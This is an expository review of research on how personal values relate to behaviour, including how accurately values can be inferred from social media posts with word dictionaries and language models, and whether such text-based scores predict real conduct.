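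When Marta hears "protecting nature", she may think of recycling and feel that she is doing her part. She would probably agree that flying less also protects nature, but she doesn't think of it when she books a holiday. Her brother associates protecting nature with flying less, but not with driving less.

### When the same act serves opposite values

People can also disagree about whether an act serves a value. Turkish people rate equality as highly as people in other European countries do, but they support gender equality less, and in Turkey valuing equality correlates slightly negatively with supporting gender equality. Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019), in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, argue that whether a value encourages or discourages an act depends on what people believe about the act. For example, someone who values nature will want an electric car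 if they believe such cars are good for nature, but will avoid one if they believe the cars harm it.

Researchers tested this in a preregistered experiment with 1,724 people. In one part, participants read about an immigrant applying for an IT job. One version added that he had faced discrimination, and another that a former employee had accused him of sexual harassment. For each extra point on a scale of how much participants valued justice and protection for all people, approval of hiring him rose by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale among those who read about the discrimination, and fell by 0.32 points among those who read about the accusation.

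A researcher who didn't know that there were two versions would have found almost nothing. Because chance decided who read which version, the slope for both groups together is roughly the average of the two slopes, (0.46 − 0.32) / 2, or 0.07. The same cancellation can happen with correlations. Suppose a share *p* of the population believes that an act serves a value, and the rest believe that it harms it. If the value and the act correlate at *r* in the first group and −*r* in the second, and the groups are otherwise alike, the correlation in the whole population is

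*pr* − (1 − *p*)*r* = (2*p* − 1)*r*

With *r* = .40, the correlation across the whole population is .32 if nine in ten people share the belief, .16 if seven in ten do, and zero if the population splits evenly. In the last case, a survey shows no connection even though everybody acts on the value to the same degree.

The experiment has two weaknesses. It measured only attitudes and intentions, and the added facts changed more than participants' beliefs, since hiring a man accused of harassment is arguably a different act. Another part of the experiment provides evidence about beliefs people already hold. Participants considered sharing a ride with a stranger who had mostly positive reviews and a few negative ones. Even when the text gave no details about safety, those who valued personal security more were less willing to go, presumably because they already believed that riding with strangers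 is risky.

Something similar probably happens outside the laboratory. The link between people's values and whether they call themselves left-wing or right-wing runs in opposite directions in post-communist countries and countries without a communist past, perhaps because "left" means different things in the two groups.

### Values with few reasons behind them

Hardly anybody argues against kindness or equality, so people seldom need to defend them. Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, proposed that many values are truisms, meaning beliefs that are widely shared and rarely questioned, and that people therefore have few arguments for them. They tested this by asking participants to analyse their reasons for holding particular values. If participants already had good reasons, recalling them should have left their ratings of the values unchanged, but the ratings changed. In a second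 experiment, the ratings changed only when the researchers had not supplied supporting arguments.

Analysing their reasons did not always make people's ratings more informative. Among people who readily adapt to the situation they are in, ratings given after this analysis predicted their related attitudes less well than their original ratings did.

People who have no reasons in mind for a value may easily set it aside when acting on it is inconvenient. Maio, Olson and colleagues (2001), in *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior*, divided people into arbitrary groups, a standard test of whether people favour their own group. Those who had thought about their reasons for valuing equality behaved in a more egalitarian way than those who had only been primed with equality. In a second experiment, people who thought about reasons for being helpful helped more than people who rated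 their positive feelings about helpfulness.

The researchers suggest that this explains some famous failures to act on values. In a 1973 study by John Darley and Daniel Batson, theology students on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway. Most of those who believed they were late did not stop, even though some were going to speak about the Good Samaritan. A lack of reasons for helping may have contributed, but so may a good reason for hurrying, since people were waiting for them.

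Having reasons for a value also seems to make people harder to argue out of it. *The vulnerability of values to attack* (Bernard, Maio and Olson, 2003) found that people who had first come up with arguments for equality were less persuaded by a message attacking it. These experiments need preregistered replications as much as the priming studies did. They may be consistent with the supermarket study, where reflection made no general difference, because the shoppers thought about what their values were and not about why anyone should hold them.

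People may also fail to notice a gap between their values and their conduct if they believe they already care more than others do. In *On being better than average in values*, Elster, Bardi and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, China, Malaysia and Israel to rate their own values and those of others. People generally said they cared more than others about the values they considered important, and less than others about those they considered unimportant. The main exception was power. Even the people who valued it most did not claim to value it more than others did.

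That pattern is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. If ratings of oneself and of others have the same spread and correlate at *r*, then a person's own rating must correlate with the difference between the two at √((1 − *r*)/2), whether or not people flatter themselves. In the first American sample, *r* was .45, so the formula gives .52, and Elster and colleagues found .48. For China, it gives .44, and they found .43. The researchers also sorted people by how highly they rate a value, which has the same problem. Also, someone who cares about nature more than most people do isn't showing bias by saying so.

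The averages are more informative, because a representative group can't, on average, be better than other people. On a six-point scale, the Americans gave benevolence 5.06 for themselves and 4.54 for others, but power 2.99 for themselves and 4.07 for others. In Malaysia there was no gap for benevolence, but there was a similar gap for power. People seem to think too well of their own values, too poorly of other people's, or both. Having different examples of a value in mind could help them do so, since Marta can compare herself with her brother on recycling while he compares himself with her on flights.

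### Is the person free to act on it?

Some people think of the value and see what it requires but can't do it. For example, a tenant who cares about the climate can't insulate a building somebody else owns. Other people could act but face disapproval, and societies differ in how much disapproval they express. Psychologists call a culture tight if it has strong norms and tolerates little deviation, and loose if it has weak norms and tolerates more.

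One would expect values to matter less in tight cultures, where people follow social norms closely. Diana Boer and Ronald Fischer found some support for this in 2013: values and attitudes tended to correlate more strongly in countries where people follow norms less closely. *The Moderating Effect of Cultural Tightness on the Influence of Personal Values* (2026) reports two experiments on environmental behaviour with less straightforward results. The researchers activated either personal values or social norms and compared both with a control condition. They measured how tight the participants' culture was in the first experiment, with 762 people, and manipulated it in the second, with 564.

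In loose contexts, only personal values affected what people intended to do, as the researchers had predicted. In tight contexts, they had expected norms to take over, but values and norms both affected intentions. They suggest that a tight context may bring both to mind more easily. Norms therefore seem to add to the influence of values without replacing it. Neither experiment found the same effects on overt behaviour, so the results don't show that people in loose cultures live by their values more than people in tight ones.

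The experiments and the comparison between countries can both be right. Strong norms can get almost everybody to recycle, just as social pressure can get almost everybody to finish school. People's values then predict little about who recycles, even if a stronger concern for nature would still make each person a little more willing to do it.

### Values as justification

People can also act first and cite a value afterwards to justify what they did. Marta may book the flight because she wants some sun, and then explain that travel makes people more open-minded. *The Rhetorical Use of Values to Justify Social and Intergroup Attitudes* (Kristiansen and Zanna, 1994) reviews research on whether people choose values to suit opinions they already hold.

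In Kristiansen and Zanna's 1988 study, students gave their attitudes to abortion on demand and to nuclear weapons in Canada. They also ranked 18 values by importance in their own lives and by relevance to each issue. Students who supported nuclear weapons considered national security more relevant than opponents did, and students who supported abortion on demand considered freedom more relevant. These differences remained when the researchers controlled for how important the values were to each student. The researchers conclude that people appeal especially to the values that support their side.

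Dickinson's study of pay separated the values people hold from the values they cite. Students recommended wage changes for seven jobs and justified them in writing. Those who ranked equality higher recommended more equitable changes, so their values apparently influenced their judgement. But the values they cited in their justifications had little to do with the ones they had ranked highest, and came instead from familiar public arguments about wages.

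The findings on relevance have another explanation. A student may support abortion on demand because she already believed it was a matter of freedom, in which case she isn't rationalising. Controlling for importance can't rule this out, because two people can value freedom equally and disagree about whether abortion is a question of freedom. Kristiansen and Zanna accept that judging a value relevant can either shape an attitude or justify one already held. In a later study, they found that values were more closely related to attitudes when people considered those values relevant to the issue.

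Measuring values before behaviour doesn't show that the values caused the behaviour. Someone who gives to charity in the year after a survey may have been giving for a decade, and may have come to value generosity because of it. A better test is to change the value, or the belief that connects it to the act, and see whether behaviour changes too. Ponizovskiy and colleagues changed beliefs in a study that used a fictional job applicant, so participants had no earlier opinion of him to defend. The experiments on reasons for equality and helpfulness went further by measuring behaviour.

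The most ambitious attempt was a television programme, broadcast by Sandra Ball-Rokeach and colleagues, that showed viewers other Americans' values and invited them to examine their own. People who watched it without interruption came to value freedom and equality more, and gave more money to related organisations, than people in a comparison city who had not seen it. This suggests that values can affect conduct, but these viewers had chosen to keep watching and may have been more generous to begin with.

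To detect justification, researchers need to reverse the experiment. They could assign people at random to perform an act, such as choosing the cheaper and more polluting product, and then ask which values matter to them or bear on the choice. If those people then ranked thrift higher, the act would have changed the stated value. In 1994, Kristiansen and Zanna proposed a related test in which researchers get people to act against their own attitudes and then let some of them express values that would justify the act. If people use values to justify themselves, those who had this opportunity should change their attitudes to fit the act more than those who did not.

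## How accurately can personal values be read from social media posts?

Most people never fill in a values questionnaire, but many write thousands of social media posts. If a computer could read their values from those posts, researchers could study whole populations without surveying them.

Accuracy depends on whether the computer is trying to identify the value a post expresses, the value a reader sees in it, or the value its author holds. Suppose a man posts "Ten years without a flight!" On an ordinary reading, the post expresses concern for nature. One friend sees that concern in it, but another thinks he is showing off, and he may mostly be saving money. Papers on "values in text" often mix up these three targets. The right one depends on the purpose. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) uses a language model to score posts for Schwartz's values so that people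 can reorder their own feeds, and for that purpose what those people see in a post matters most. A psychologist who wants to replace a questionnaire needs to know which values the author holds.

### Learning from people who answered a questionnaire

To predict the values that authors hold, researchers usually go through four steps:

1. They recruit people who share their posts and also fill in a value questionnaire, such as one of Schwartz's.
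2. They turn each person's posts into numbers called features, for example the percentage of her words that concern family.
3. They fit a model, which weights the features so that the result comes as close as possible to the questionnaire scores.
4. They apply the model to people it has not seen and compare its predictions with those people's questionnaires.

The last step matters because a model with many features will also fit chance patterns in the sample. Researchers often use cross-validation, in which they split the sample into, say, ten parts, fit the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested it on every part.

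Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Individuals’ Personal Values from Social Media Word Use*, followed this procedure with 799 Reddit users, who had written an average of over 20,000 words each. They counted words with LIWC, a program whose dictionary sorts words into categories such as family, anxiety and swearing. They combined Schwartz's ten values into five broader ones because some of the ten had very low reliability in their short questionnaire.

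Many of the links between values and word use made sense. People who valued openness to change swore more and wrote less about family, while people who valued self-transcendence used more words like "we" and "with". But no single word category correlated with any value at more than about .18.

Chen and colleagues then combined the word categories in two tests. In one, a regression, the predicted values correlated with the questionnaire scores at .35 to .41, about as strongly as attitudes correlate with behaviour. These figures are probably too high, because they mention cross-validation only for the other test. With about 50 word categories and 799 people, an ordinary regression would produce a correlation of about √(50/798), or .25, from pure noise.

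In the cross-validated test, models had to say whether a user was in the upper or lower half on each value. Chen and colleagues measured success by the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random user from the upper half above a random user from the lower half. Guessing gives .50, and their best models reached .56 to .61. If predictions and scores follow a bell curve, an AUC can be turned into a correlation with the formula

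AUC = 1/2 + (2/π) arcsin(*r*/√2)

which gives correlations of about .13 to .24. The models put between 55% and 59% of users in the correct half. Chen and colleagues themselves conclude that word use can help to rank people but can't accurately classify an individual.

### Counting value words

*Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary* (Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues, 2020) presents a word list designed to measure values, which LIWC was not. Experts assigned candidate words to the ten Schwartz values, and the researchers kept the 1,068 that tended to occur together with other words for the same value in real texts. A computer calculates the share of a text's words that belongs to each value, then centres these scores much as researchers centre questionnaire ratings.

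The dictionary rests on the assumption that people refer more often to what they care about, whether they speak well or badly of it. "Safe" and "danger" therefore both count towards security. Take an invented post of 20 words:

*The road past our school is dangerous. My goal this year is a safe crossing for every child who walks.*

Suppose the dictionary lists "dangerous" and "safe" under security and "goal" under self-direction, and contains none of the post's other 17 words. Security then scores 2/20, or 10%, and self-direction scores 5%. The average over the ten values is 1.5%, and subtracting it gives centred scores of +8.5 for security, +3.5 for self-direction and −1.5 for each of the others. The high security score is correct, but benevolence gets the same −1.5 as hedonism, even though most readers would also see some kindness in the post.

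Three other posts of 20 words get exactly the same scores:

| Post | What changes | Security score |
|---|---|---|
| Our road is not dangerous, and a safe crossing is not my goal. I would rather have much lower taxes. | Negation | +8.5 |
| Oh no, a dangerous road! Quick, wrap every child in foam. My goal in life is a safe, boring world. | Irony | +8.5 |
| The mayor says our road is dangerous and that her goal is a safe crossing. I have no opinion yet. | Someone else's opinion | +8.5 |

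When Ponizovskiy and colleagues adjusted word scores in a set of essays for negation and for words such as "very" and "but", the average correlation with the writers' questionnaires fell slightly, from .16 to .14. One likely reason is that people also negate words for things they value. A parent who writes "this road is not safe" cares about safety, but reversing the score of "safe" because it follows "not" would count the sentence against safety.

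Over thousands of words, some of these errors should cancel out. The researchers tested the dictionary on essays and Facebook updates that Boyd and colleagues had collected along with questionnaires. In the essays, where people wrote about their values and their week, dictionary scores for seven of the ten values correlated significantly with questionnaire scores, at .12 to .31. On Facebook, six values did, at .10 to .16. Power, security and conformity did not correlate significantly in either. People who used many words for power or security tended to value self-direction instead, perhaps because they worry less about what others think of them.

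The dictionary also measures a person somewhat inconsistently. Among 1,235 bloggers who wrote in both 2003 and 2004, the centred scores for the two years correlated at only .32 on average. If that is the dictionary's reliability and the questionnaire's is .61, dictionary and questionnaire scores could correlate at up to √(.32 × .61), or .44, even if they measured exactly the same thing. The Facebook correlations are far below that, so random error can't be the only reason they are low.

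Ponizovskiy and colleagues also compared each person's whole ranking of the ten values. The ranking from Facebook correlated with the one from the questionnaire at .33, but much of this is because most people rank their values in a similar order. After the researchers removed the effect of this shared order, the correlation fell to .10. In an earlier study, ratings by someone who knew the person well scored .66 on the same measure.

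### The Singapore model

*On Predicting Personal Values of Social Media Users using Community-Specific Language Features* (Silva, Lo and Lim, 2020) reports the best published scores for predicting values from word counts. The study used the Facebook posts of 125 students in Singapore, about 3,000 per student, along with the students' profiles and answers to Schwartz's survey.

They made two improvements. First, they added 9,640 words to LIWC from Singlish, the local mixture of English, Malay and Chinese dialects, in which "chim" means difficult. Second, they used the circle of values, so if a student's posts suggest low conservation, their model raises its estimate of her openness to change.

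With posts and profiles together, the model reached AUCs of .72 to .87 in cross-validation, which correspond to correlations of about .48 to .77 by the formula above. On the same students, a commercial IBM product reached AUCs of .47 to .59, and a model in the style of Chen and colleagues reached .44 to .62.

If these results are right, some values can be inferred from word counts nearly as accurately as a close friend could judge them. One reason for doubt is that most of the improvement came from using only the 15 most useful word categories, rather than from Singlish or the circle. With standard LIWC and posts alone, that step raised the AUC for hedonism from .44 to .67 and for conservation from .49 to .71.

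It therefore matters whether the researchers chose the 15 categories again in each round of cross-validation or only once, using all 125 students. Their description doesn't make clear which they did. Even if none of the 90 categories were related to values, the 15 strongest correlations in a sample of 125 would average about .17 by chance. If the categories were chosen only once, a model built on those 15 could reach an AUC of around .75 on the students held out for testing, because those students' data had already been used to choose the categories. The AUC would be somewhat lower because the categories overlap, but chance could still explain a large part of the result.

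Silva and colleagues then took a version of the model that uses only posts and applied it to 85,308 Twitter users in Singapore. None of these users had filled in a questionnaire, so the researchers checked whether the predicted values formed the expected pattern. They did, with conservation and openness to change correlating at −.44. But the model had learned from the students' data to predict a lower score for one when the other is high, so it would tend to produce this pattern even where its predictions were wrong.

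### Language models

Language models can in principle tell the four posts about the road apart, and earlier trained classifiers already attempted this. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) uses one model to decide whether a text is relevant to a value and another to decide whether the text is for or against that value. Irony remained difficult for these models. One Reddit user wrote that having to lie to get out of working on Saturdays is "funny and wholesome smh" (shaking my head). The models labelled this as negative towards self-direction, though the writer seems to be complaining about having too little freedom.

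*Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses two language models to score bloggers' values. The first breaks a blog into short statements, such as a wish to do well in the next exam. The second judges which values each statement supports or opposes, and these judgments are averaged to give the blogger's score for each value. On test items taken from questionnaires, the second model was 90% accurate at judging whether a value was relevant and 91.5% accurate at judging whether the item supported or opposed it.

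Blogs are harder to score than short, clear statements. Ye and colleagues had no questionnaires from the writers of the 791 blogs they scored, so they compared their scores with those from the Personal Values Dictionary. The two sets of scores correlated at only .04 to .09 for the four broad groups of values. This is hardly evidence either way, though Ye and colleagues take it as support because the correlations are positive. On Facebook, the dictionary's scores correlated with people's questionnaires at only .05 to .16 for the same four groups, so even a method that reproduced the questionnaires perfectly would barely correlate with the dictionary.

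In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested a language model against questionnaires, using private chats instead of public posts. Twenty people each sent a chatbot about 160 messages over a month, and a model predicted their answers to Schwartz's 57 questions about values. The predictions agreed moderately with people's own answers when the answers were combined into a score for each value. The model overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition, possibly because people tell a chatbot about their plans and seldom mention customs they take for granted.

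Thirteen of the 20 participants were convinced after the study that AI can understand human values. This is weak evidence of accuracy, since a description that fits most people can also seem perceptive. Twenty people are also too few to estimate accuracy well. If a model's scores correlated at .40 with a personal value in a group that size, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to .72.

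A larger test looked at personality, which is easier to compare across studies. *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* (2024) compared inferences from the posts of 1,000 people with their self-reports. GPT-4's scores were distributed more like the self-reports than GPT-3.5's were, but both models rated people as less agreeable, less conscientious and more neurotic than they rated themselves. The models in all these studies are now old, and current ones may well do better, but how accurately current models infer the values of a post's author remains largely unmeasured.

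### Do readers agree?

In most recent work with language models, researchers have the model identify the values a post expresses, and they usually check its answers against those of human readers. This assumes that readers agree. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested that assumption in *Whose Values?* (2026), using 5,211 posts from the feeds of American users of X. They chose the posts so that rarer values would also appear. After some training, 1,079 people each read 30 posts and rated, from 0 to 6, how strongly each post expressed each of 19 values.

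The readers all saw concern for other people in the post "Not all disabilities are visible!", and none saw tradition. But they disagreed about humility. Some took the post as a reminder not to judge too quickly, and others saw little humility in it.

Epstein and colleagues measured agreement by comparing the order in which the 19 values came out for each post, using a rank correlation:

| Compared with one reader's ratings | Average rank correlation |
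|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without further training | .165 |
| Another reader | .201 |
| The average of the post's other readers | .260 |
| GPT-4o, trained on 600 posts that readers agreed about | .294 |
| The trained model, adjusted to the individual reader | .334 |

These figures understate agreement. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are zero. If two readers each see a trace of only one value, and it is a different value for each, they agree about the other 17 but their ratings have a correlation of about −.05. If neither sees any values, the correlation is undefined, so the researchers had to exclude these cases of perfect agreement. Comparisons between rows are more informative than the individual figures. The trained model predicted a reader's ratings better than another person's ratings did, and about as well as the average of eight or more people's ratings.

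Low agreement limits any classifier, however good. Suppose a rating consists of something that all readers share and something peculiar to the one reader, and let *c* be the correlation between two readers. By the same formula as for adding up many acts, a model that captured the shared part perfectly would correlate with the average of *k* readers at

√(*kc* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*))

With *c* = .20, this gives the following ceilings.

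| Readers per post | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | .45 |
| 3 | .65 |
| 6 | .77 |
| 12 | .87 |

The formula applies to ordinary correlations, so it is only a rough guide to rank correlations. It suggests that the trained model's .294 is stronger than it looks, because a perfect model with no information about the reader would reach only about .45. A low score against a single reader can therefore mean that the model is poor or that the reader is unusual.

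A model can exceed this ceiling if it is given information about the reader. Epstein and colleagues asked each participant 25 extra questions about posts that tend to divide people, and used the answers to adjust the predictions. This improved the predictions, which shows that the disagreement between readers is not just carelessness. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly readers held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. The labels used to train a classifier therefore partly reflect the people who supplied them.

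Averaging the judgments of more readers gives a better estimate of how readers in general interpret a post, but it doesn't reveal the author's own values. Milkova, Rudnev and Okolskaya (2023) warn in *Detecting value-expressive text posts in Russian social media* that people's posts consist largely of stock phrases from their culture, which need not express their personal values. For example, a thousand readers could agree that a copied New Year's greeting expresses benevolence and still learn almost nothing about the person who posted it.

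Measuring what posts express more accurately can't make up for a weak link between people's values and their posts. Suppose that how strongly people hold a value correlates at .30 with how strongly their posts express it, and that a model's scores correlate at .80 with what the posts express. If the model's errors are unrelated to people's values, its scores will correlate with those values at .30 × .80, or .24. A model that measured what the posts express perfectly would reach only .30. A model trained to predict questionnaire answers from posts could do better, because it can also use clues that don't express a particular value, such as swearing, which was more common among Reddit users who valued openness to change.

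## Do values found in people's writing predict what they do?

Boyd and colleagues argue that a score computed from someone's writing usually predicts their behaviour better than their questionnaire does, even when the two disagree. Their 767 participants completed the value essays and the Schwartz survey described earlier, and also wrote an essay about everything they had done in the past seven days. They did these tasks in random order.

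A program then grouped words that tended to appear in the same essays into themes. The essays about values produced 16 themes, such as work ("work", "best", "hard", "job", "goal"), and the essays about the past week produced 27, such as chores, gaming and pet care. A person's score on a theme is the percentage of their words that belong to it. Boyd and colleagues counted a value and a behaviour theme as linked if they shared at least 1% of their variance, a correlation of about .10 or more in either direction. The themes from the value essays were linked to 14 of the 27 behaviour themes, while the survey was linked to only 6. Boyd and colleagues conclude that people's own words predict everyday behaviour better than the survey does.

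A correlation of .10 is small, so neither method predicts much about an individual. But chance can't explain the difference between the methods. With 767 people, two unrelated measures reach a correlation of .10 about once in 180 tests. Chance alone would therefore produce about 2.4 links in the 432 tests of the 16 text themes and about 1.5 in the 270 tests of the ten survey values. The actual numbers were about 24 and 15.

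The two methods also found links at about the same rate, in between 5% and 6% of tests. The essays had more links largely because they had more themes. The survey's links were also more concentrated, with 15 of them falling on 6 behaviours, probably because an activity that attracts people with one value often puts off people with the opposing one. The essays therefore covered more of daily life than the survey, but didn't necessarily predict any particular activity better. A fairer comparison would fit both sets of scores to half of the participants and see which set better predicted the behaviour of the other half.

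### Predicting text from text

The larger problem is that the behaviour was also measured from text, written by the same person in the same session. Some people write about their children whatever the question is, and the word "child" is in both the value theme about family and the behaviour theme about family care. Similarly, "money" and "spend" are in both the value theme about indulgence and the behaviour theme about finances. A woman who wrote half an hour earlier that faith guides her life may also be more likely to remember that she went to church on Sunday.

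In the earlier example of single-source inflation, a shared reporting habit added .16 to a correlation. A writing habit of that strength would raise the correlation between two unrelated measures above the .10 threshold. Such habits inflate the survey's correlations less, because people rate their values with numbers and describe their week in words.

Boyd and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire about recent behaviour, and they report that the answers corresponded very strongly with the essays. This suggests that people wrote about things they had done. But the essays and the questionnaire are both self-reports, and the paper doesn't compare how well the two ways of measuring values match the questionnaire answers.

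The second study used the status updates of 130,828 Facebook users who had each written at least 200 words. Boyd and colleagues counted how often these updates used the value words from the first study, and extracted a new set of themes from them to represent behaviour. Again the value words had many links with the behaviour themes, while the survey answers, which came from only 1,260 of the users, had few.

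This time both measures came from the same posts. Boyd and colleagues removed words that appeared in both sets of themes, but related words still occur together. "God" belongs to the value theme about faith and "bless" to the behaviour theme about religiosity, so a user who ends her posts with "God bless" scores on both. Other behaviour themes, such as severe weather ("thunderstorm", "tornado", "warning") and web links, are unlikely to describe things people do because of their values. The study shows that some topics in people's writing predict other topics in their writing. Boyd and colleagues criticise earlier research for comparing one part of a person's self-image with another, and their own results are open to the same objection.

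### Newspapers and speeches

Comparing words with records that other people keep avoids this problem. Bardi, Calogero and Mullen (2008), in *A New Archival Approach to the Study of Values and Value–Behavior Relations*, made this comparison for the United States as a whole. They chose three words for each of the ten Schwartz values and calculated the share of American newspaper pages that contained all three, for every year from 1900 to 2000. They then compared each value with one national statistic that should reflect it.

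| Value | Words | National statistic | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | excitement, novelty, thrill | Films released per person | .89 |
| Security | security, safety, protection | Share of workers who are police or guards | .76 |
| Conformity | restraint, regard, consideration | Births outside marriage (reversed) | .70 |
| Self-direction | independence, freedom, liberty | Turnout in national elections | .57 |
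| Hedonism | luxury, pleasure, delight | Alcohol consumption | .50 |
| Benevolence | kindness, charity, mercy | Deportations (reversed) | .48 |
| Universalism | unity, justice, equality | Share of income given to the charity United Way | .47 |
| Achievement | achievement, ambition, success | Patents per person | .35 |
| Power | power, strength, control | Share of population in the armed forces | .33 |
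| Tradition | tradition, custom, respect | Churches per person | .09 |

The average correlation was .56 for these ten pairs and .07 for the 90 pairs that don't match, such as hedonism words and patents. Some of the statistics are odd choices. Bardi and colleagues say they found no national measure of helping people one knows, so they used deportations as the closest substitute.

Correlations between long historical series are easy to misread, because any two things that rise over a century will correlate. When Bardi and colleagues controlled for the year, the average for the matching pairs fell to .33 and for the others to .02. That removes a steady trend but not slower waves, such as a rise over thirty years followed by a fall. Neighbouring years resemble each other, so 101 years contain much less information than 101 separate observations. If the two series correlate with their own previous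 year at *a* and *b*, the effective number of observations is roughly

*n*(1 − *ab*) / (1 + *ab*)

With *a* and *b* both at .9, 101 years give about as much information as 11 independent observations. Two unrelated series would then have a correlation above .60 or below −.60 about one time in twenty. Bardi and colleagues decided against a method that allows for such patterns, partly because the ups and downs might be meaningful and partly because their data had gaps.

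The pairs that don't match show how large these accidental correlations can be. They average only .07 because large positive and negative correlations cancel out. Ignoring the signs, they average .31. Power words correlated at .79 with donations to United Way, far more strongly than words about justice and equality did. Still, drift alone wouldn't make the matching pairs correlate more strongly than the others. For five of the ten statistics, the matching value had the highest correlation of the ten, when chance would produce about one such match. There is probably some real connection between what American newspapers wrote about and what Americans did.

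It is less clear that people's values explain the connection. Newspapers report events, so they write about security when a war starts. They also carry film advertisements that promise thrills and excitement, which could explain much of the .89 correlation. A correlation across years also can't show that the people who talk about freedom are the ones who vote. Bardi and colleagues call for a study that compares individuals, using their word list and objective records of behaviour.

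Research on speeches and public statements looks at individuals and small groups, and it suggests that words often follow events. Ronald Fischer (2017) reviews several such studies in a chapter of Roccas and Sagiv's book:

- In nearly 200 years of speeches by Finland's monarchs and presidents, security values became more common during wars and economic crises. On religious occasions, speakers mentioned spirituality, conformity and tradition more often, whoever was speaking.
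- Astronauts referred more to universalism after returning from space, but not to benevolence. Their references to power also increased, mainly because they mentioned social recognition more.
- Branches of al-Qa'ida mentioned universalism and self-direction less as a major attack approached. Because such attacks take a long time to plan, Fischer infers that the decision came first and the change in language followed.

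The last result shows why prediction and causation need separate tests. If the decision to attack changed the language, the values in the statements didn't cause the attack, but an intelligence analyst could still use the change to predict it. The analyst would need to know how often the same change occurs without an attack.

These studies have their own difficulties. Presidents have speechwriters, and the human raters who score the texts may know what happened next. Fischer also reports that he and Diana Boer tried in 2013 to pool research on values and actual behaviour, but found too few studies of any one behaviour.

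### Jobs and loans

Very little research seems to compare values inferred from people's writing with records of what those people did. A search in December 2026, with one query each on the preprint server arXiv, the medical database PubMed and the open web, found no study that used recorded donations, purchases or votes this way. A search this small could easily have missed some.

Several studies come close to testing this. Hoover, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Moral framing and charitable donation*, measured real donations, but the moral language was in the appeals donors read, not in their own writing. Two economists writing in The Conversation analysed the tweets of over 20,000 people who had used a hashtag that Wikipedia suggests to donors, and found that people are more likely to give when they feel happier. They scored the tweets for mood, but the same approach could work for values.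 Its main weakness is that it misses everyone who donates without announcing it, and those donors may well have different values.

In computer science, "behaviour" sometimes refers only to behaviour described in text. *From Values to Opinions* (2023) gives a language model a set of human values and has it predict behaviour in 500 written scenarios, so it doesn't measure what people actually do. *EAVIT* (2025) reasonably argues that a selfish person is unlikely to admit on a questionnaire that she doesn't care about others, but might reveal this online. Its case study can't test this, because it uses texts from virtual people based on the survey answers of 20 real people, then compares the values it finds with those same answers.

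In *Social media-predicted personality traits and values…*, Kern, McCarthy and colleagues (2019) ran the tweets of 128,279 people through a commercial IBM product that scored each person on five personality traits and five values. From these ten scores, they predicted which of ten occupations a person had. They were right more than 70% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and many of the errors were between similar jobs, such as data scientist and software engineer.

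A job is a good example of conduct, since people spend much of their lives at work and their values may affect which career they choose. But Kern and colleagues took people's occupations from the same Twitter profiles as their tweets. Teachers tweet about school and programmers about code, and the IBM product calculates its scores from the words people use. An IBM product, probably the same one, did little better than guessing when Silva and colleagues used it to predict the questionnaire values of students in Singapore. If the scores are weakly related to values but strongly related to jobs, a likely explanation is that they reflect job vocabulary. The tweets also came after people had entered their professions, so they can't show whether values predicted career choice.

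The best evidence on recorded conduct comes from loans. On the American website Prosper.com, people asked strangers for unsecured loans and could describe themselves in their own words. Herzenstein, Sonenshein and Dholakia counted the identities that borrowers claimed in these descriptions, such as being trustworthy, successful or moral. These identities are claims about what kind of person the borrower is, not Schwartz values. Borrowers wrote the descriptions before they received the loans, and the website recorded whether they repaid.

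Borrowers who claimed more identities got more funding and were less likely to repay. Claims to be trustworthy or successful helped most with lenders, but they predicted repayment less well than claims about morality or economic hardship. *How accounts shape lending decisions through fostering perceived trustworthiness*, which shares an author with that study, similarly found that explaining their circumstances helped borrowers get loans, but that loans with explanations had performed worse two years later.

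Some people who call themselves trustworthy may be lying, and Herzenstein and colleagues think that some claims are meant to mislead. But selection could produce the same pattern even if every borrower were honest, because researchers can observe repayment only on loans that lenders funded. Someone with poor finances needs a good story to get a loan, while someone with excellent finances doesn't. Suppose that finances and story are unrelated among applicants, and that lenders give them equal weight and fund the better half. Finances and story will then correlate at −.47 among the funded loans. If lenders gave the story less weight, the correlation would be weaker but still negative. Controlling for credit history accounts only for the part of a borrower's finances that the researchers can see.

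Whichever explanation is right, descriptions of good character predicted worse repayment, so a lending system that counted them in an applicant's favor would have selected people who were less likely to repay.

### What people post and what they leave out

Like loan applicants, people who post online choose what to write and have readers in mind. Some hardly write at all. Kern and colleagues began with 1.5 million Twitter users who named an occupation in their profiles, but only about 9% had written enough for the software to score them. The Facebook users in Boyd and colleagues' study had an average age of 25. A method that works for people like these may not work for older people who rarely post.

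Even frequent posters seldom write about right and wrong. In *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* (Atari, Mehl and colleagues, 2023), 581 people estimated that, on average, 21.5% of their daily conversation touched on morality. Trained readers found moral content in 4.7% of 50,961 short snippets of talk from 542 other people, recorded at random moments by a phone app. Computer analysis found it in 2.2% of 111,886 Facebook posts by 3,822 people.

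The first two figures aren't quite comparable. If friends talk for an hour and spend five minutes on whether a colleague behaved badly, the conversation touched on morality, but most snippets from it would not. The Facebook figure is more important here. Those users had written about 29 posts each. If all of them were equally likely to post about morality, roughly half would have written no moral posts. Schwartz's values cover more than morality, and posts about parties or promotions may also reveal something about a person's values. But a computer would often have no posts about kindness or fairness to analyze.

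What people do post depends on their audience, real or imagined. Marta might post a picture of her lentil stew if her friends are environmentalists but not if they are cattle farmers, though she eats the same food either way. The Finnish speeches show how strong this effect can be. Different rulers expressed similar values on religious occasions, so a computer analysis of those speeches alone would reveal more about the occasion than about the speaker.

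Readers also reward some values more than others. *The Effects of Moral Framing on Online Fundraising Outcomes* (2025) analysed GoFundMe campaigns and found that those emphasising loyalty to one's group received more donations and comments in every category. People who notice this have a reason to write about loyalty whether or not they are loyal.

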